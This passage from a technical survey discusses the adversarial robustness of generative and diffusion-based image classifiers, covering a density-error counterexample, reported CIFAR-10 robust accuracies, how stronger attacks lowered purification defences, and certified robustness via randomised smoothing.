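Fetaya and colleagues proved that a small average error in the density does not rule out the problem, though a better density model might remove it. Their counterexample has two classes in d dimensions. Almost all of class 0 lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and 1 + Δ, and almost all of class 1 lies much further out. Both classes also have a tiny share of their points inside the ball of radius 1, where class 0 is far more common. The learned model matches class 1 exactly but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell.

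In an example with d = 1,000 and Δ = 0.1, the ball contains one in 10,000 points of class 0 and one in 100 million points of class 1, so a point in the ball belongs to class 0 with odds of 10,000 to 1. But in 1,000 dimensions the ball makes up only about 4 × 10⁻⁴² of the combined volume, so the model places almost none of class 0's probability there and labels the whole ball as class 1. An attacker can move any point in the shell, where almost half of all data lies, into the ball with a step of at most about 0.1. This changes the model's label but not the true label, and it raises the density under the model, so a density threshold cannot detect the attack.

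The learned distribution differs from the true one by only about 0.004 nats in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity that maximum-likelihood training minimises. It is wrong only in regions that contain about one in 20,000 data points. The geometry is artificial, but the mechanism is the same as in the spheres example, where a rare error can lie close to most of the data.

### Diffusion classifiers

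Diffusion models learn much more accurate image distributions than the flow models of 2019. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, turned one into a classifier. They add noise n to an image and let the model predict that noise once for each class. The class with the smallest prediction error wins, because the average error gives a lower bound on the log density:

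$$\log p(x|y)\ \ge\ -\,\mathbb{E}_{n,t}\big[w_t\,\|\hat n(x_t,t,y)-n\|_2^2\big]+C.$$

Here x_t is the image at noise level t, n̂ is the prediction for class y, w_t is a weight and C is a constant small enough to ignore.

The main version, the Robust Diffusion Classifier, first changes each pixel by up to 8/255 to make the image more probable, without using a label. This step is called likelihood maximisation. The table gives results on 512 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack, with gradients adapted to each defence.

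| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust, 8/255 per value | Robust, Euclidean 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, an earlier generative classifier | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| Likelihood maximisation, then an ordinary network | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |
| Adversarial training on generated images, 8/255 | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |
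| Adversarial training on generated images, Euclidean | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% |

Two other earlier generative classifiers had no robust accuracy, despite standard accuracy above 95%. The diffusion classifier did far better than any of the earlier ones without training on attacks, which supports the hypothesis for density error. But at 8/255 it had only half the robust accuracy of adversarial training. An ordinary network placed behind the likelihood maximisation step reached 71.68%, so most of the diffusion classifier's rise to 75.67% came from that step. Likelihood maximisation is a form of purification, the type of defence that failed in PixelDefend.

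Chen and colleagues attribute the plain version's weakness to the gap between their diffusion model and an ideal one. They derived the ideal model for a finite set of images, and the classifier built on it had a robust accuracy of 100%. However, that set included the test images with their labels. The ideal classifier compares an input with the known images of each class, and an attacked image is still very close to its original, so the classifier was almost certain to label it correctly. The result doesn't show how an accurate density learned from training images alone would perform.

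A better test used the same diffusion model but fewer noise levels to estimate the density. This cruder estimate significantly reduced robust accuracy and barely changed standard accuracy. However, the experiment used only 100 images.

### What stronger attacks changed

The figure of 75.67% depends on Chen and colleagues' own attacks. Computing the exact gradient through five steps of likelihood maximisation takes too much memory, so their attack treated this stage as if it left the image unchanged. With a single step they could compute both, and robust accuracy was 69.53% with the exact gradient and 69.92% with the approximation. Repeated gradient calculations also gave nearly the same direction, so randomness probably did not make the defence look stronger than it was. These checks are reassuring, but they do not test the five-step version with its exact gradient. RobustBench excludes defences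 that use randomness or optimisation at test time because, as *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* explains, adaptive attacks often break them.

Related defences give reason for caution, because their measured robustness has fallen under stronger attacks. DiffPure adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 71.29%, but Chen and colleagues lowered this to 44.53% by attacking with exact gradients and a better step size. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) fixed the random numbers used in diffusion purification, so that the attack targeted the exact function being tested, and robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. This is a severe test, because a real attacker may not know the random numbers in advance.

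*TARO* (2026) reported 0.0% accuracy for two diffusion purifiers under DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes. The test used 64 images in each of three trials and limited perceptual difference instead of the size of each pixel change, so the figure isn't comparable with those at 8/255. Two newer purifiers, including TARO's own, kept substantially more of their accuracy.

*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) proposed an approach that takes less compute, training a small classifier on the internal features of a frozen diffusion model. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* found that this classifier's robust accuracy dropped substantially when the attack averaged its gradients over many random draws of the noise. With the noise fixed, such features withstood small perturbations better than a standard network did, but they still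 needed adversarial training to be competitive.

Diffusion classifiers require a lot of computation, which limits both their use and their testing. With ten classes and 1,000 noise levels, the basic method runs the network 10,000 times per image. Chen and colleagues cut this to 1,000 by predicting the noise for all classes at once, but *ADBM* (2024) still puts the computation required at several hundred times that of its own purifier. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), which found advantages for generative classifiers under natural shifts in the data, calls the computation required by the diffusion versions "impractically high".

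### A guarantee that no attack can lower

Instead of testing robustness with attacks, *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proved that a diffusion classifier's output can change only at a limited rate as the image changes. For the plain classifier, this limit guaranteed that the label would stay the same only up to an average Euclidean distance of 0.156, and it could never guarantee more than 0.39.

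They obtained larger distances with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If the winning class gets at least a share p_A of the votes and every other class at most p_B, no perturbation shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the result of the vote. When p_B = 1 − p_A, this is the half-space formula from the discussion of random noise, now as a guarantee. For noise of σ = 0.25 and a 99% majority, R is about 0.58.

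An ordinary classifier does badly on such noisy copies because it learned from clean images, whereas a diffusion model trains on images at every noise level. Chen and colleagues adapted their classifier to estimate the density of a noisy image directly. On CIFAR-10, its standard accuracy was 91.2%, and its certified accuracy was 82.2% at a Euclidean budget of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. These figures beat the previous best by 4.1 to 6.1 points without extra data.

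At a Euclidean distance of 0.5, the best adversarially trained networks classify about 85% to 87% of images correctly under attack. A stronger attack could lower that figure but not the certified one. The guarantee does not cover the usual budget of 8/255 per value, which allows a Euclidean distance of up to 1.7. It covers larger perturbations when the classifier labels noisy images more reliably, so here a better fit to the distribution of noisy images directly increases provable robustness.
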